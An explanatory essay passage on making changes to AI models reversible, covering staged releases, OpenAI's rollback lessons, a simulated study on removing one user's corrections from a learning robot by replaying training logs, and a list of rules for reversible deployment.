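Some harms also take longer to appear than the trial lasts. OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Nobody may be watching when one program passes Claude Code's output directly to another. A commenter cited in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* pointed out that in such pipelines a drop in quality can go unnoticed until several tasks later.

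A staged release therefore works best when the developer also runs the tests for the protected set at each stage and has people read a sample of conversations. Reading conversations would help with problems of tone, which "don't always show up in benchmarks", according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026).

### Removing one person's corrections from a robot

OpenAI could at least restore an entire earlier version. That is a poor solution for a household robot that has learned from several people in turn. If one of them moves out or is found to have taught it something harmful, restoring the version from before that person arrived would also erase everything the others have taught it since.

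Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *Who Taught the Robot That?*, studied this problem in two simulated tasks, with programs playing the users. In Delivery2D, a robot carries an object through a high or a low gap in a wall and puts it down in a goal area. In Arm3, a three-jointed arm lifts an object over a block and places it on a shelf. Users disagree about which gap or elbow direction the robot should use, where in the permitted area it should put the object, and how fast it should move. They take turns correcting the robot, which trains after each session on the new corrections, some earlier ones, and its original demonstrations.

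One user, H, prefers a drop point just outside the goal area or, in Arm3, off the shelf. A robot that satisfies this preference fails the task, even though it looks like any other preference about position. After learning from H and two ordinary users, the arm succeeded in 33% of attempts, compared with 60% when it had not learned from H. Before any corrections it had succeeded in 92%, so learning from ordinary users alone also lowered its success rate considerably.

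Removing a user properly means producing the robot that would exist if that user had never taken part. Pathak and Krishna could produce this robot by rerunning the whole simulation without the user. They checked how close each removal method came to it, allowing for the small differences caused by randomness in training.

When users corrected the robot by taking over the controls, replaying the log worked. The method has three steps:

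1. Restore the version saved just before the user's first session.
2. Repeat every later session in its original order, with the same random seeds, but leave out that user's sessions.
3. Use the resulting robot in place of the current one.

In both tasks, the result was as close to the target as training noise allowed. Deleting the user's data and retraining on everything else in one pass did worse. In Delivery2D, the result of that method was about 30% further from the target than noise alone would explain. The later sessions no longer came last in training, so the robot shifted towards whoever corrected it first in each round. Replaying the sessions in shuffled order also did worse than replaying them in the original order.

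The replay works less well if people only nudge the robot. The log then records a blend of two actions:

a = (1 − α)a_robot + αa_user

Here a_robot is what the robot would have done, a_user is what the person wanted, and α is the strength of the nudge. Suppose Ben has taught the robot to move at 1.0 metre per second, and Ana, who wants 0.4, nudges it with α = 0.3. The log records 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82. Without Ben's teaching, the robot would have moved at 0.6, and Ana's nudge would have produced 0.54. If Ben later leaves and the operator deletes all his corrections, Ana's corrections still teach the robot to move at 0.82.

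For nudges with α between 0.2 and 0.6, replay ended further from the target than noise could explain, and for α up to 0.45 it kept too much of the removed user's habits. The researchers also tried rebuilding each correction during the replay, but this fixed only part of the problem, even when they gave the program every user's true wishes, which no operator would know. Ben had also changed where the robot went, and therefore which mistakes Ana saw, so the log has no corrections from her for the mistakes she never saw.

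If an operator ignores H from now on and lets the other users continue teaching, some of H's influence can remain. H's harmful drop point faded quickly because the other users corrected it every time. H's choice of gap lasted longer. Even when all the remaining users preferred the other gap, the habit levelled off at 15% of its original strength because training kept reusing H's old corrections. The habit almost disappeared after the researchers deleted those corrections from the stored data.

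Finding the person responsible can also be difficult. Estimating each user's influence by replay identified H among three users in 85 to 95% of runs. With six users whose preferences were random, the replay ranking was only weakly related to the true ranking of influence, and no better than counting each person's corrections.

The experiments used small networks and perfectly consistent users, and the effects were often not much larger than the noise. Real people change their minds and mix takeovers with nudges, which would probably make a clean removal harder.

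### Rules for making a change reversible

1. Release one change at a time, and test it together with everything already in use. OpenAI's changes looked harmless separately, so separate tests aren't enough. If two changes have to overlap, the developer can assign each at random, independently of the other. Some users then get neither change, some get one and some get both, which shows what each does alone and whether they interact.
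2. Record every change with its date and the models and users it affects, and attach the version of the model and prompt to every session. For a robot that learns from people, also record who gave each correction, the robot's own intended action, the order of the training updates and their random seeds.
3. Save an earlier version and run the safety tests on it too. GG shows that the previous version may have the same fault.
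4. Keep manner in a prompt, a setting or a removable adapter where possible. OpenAI changed its prompt in one night but needed another day to replace the model. The GPT-5 system card warns, however, that prompts have less effect than further training, so a prompt may only limit the damage until the developer can replace the model.
5. Test the system with the adapter removed. Pathak and Krishna gave each user a separate adapter, and deleting one cut the arm's success from 76% to 2%. The adapters had trained while the others were active and had come to depend on one another. An adapter is safe to remove only if the rest of the system works without it.
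6. Before release, decide which results would stop or reverse it, and who can make that decision. If expert testers say that something feels off, have them collect examples and turn these into a test before the launch.

For a household robot, the log needed for a clean removal is also a privacy risk, because it contains data about the person who asked to be removed. Every version of the robot saved after that person's first session carries the same risk. Pathak and Krishna recommend deleting the log and those versions once the replay is complete. The operator should save and test the replayed robot first, because the deletion also removes the recent versions the operator could otherwise restore.
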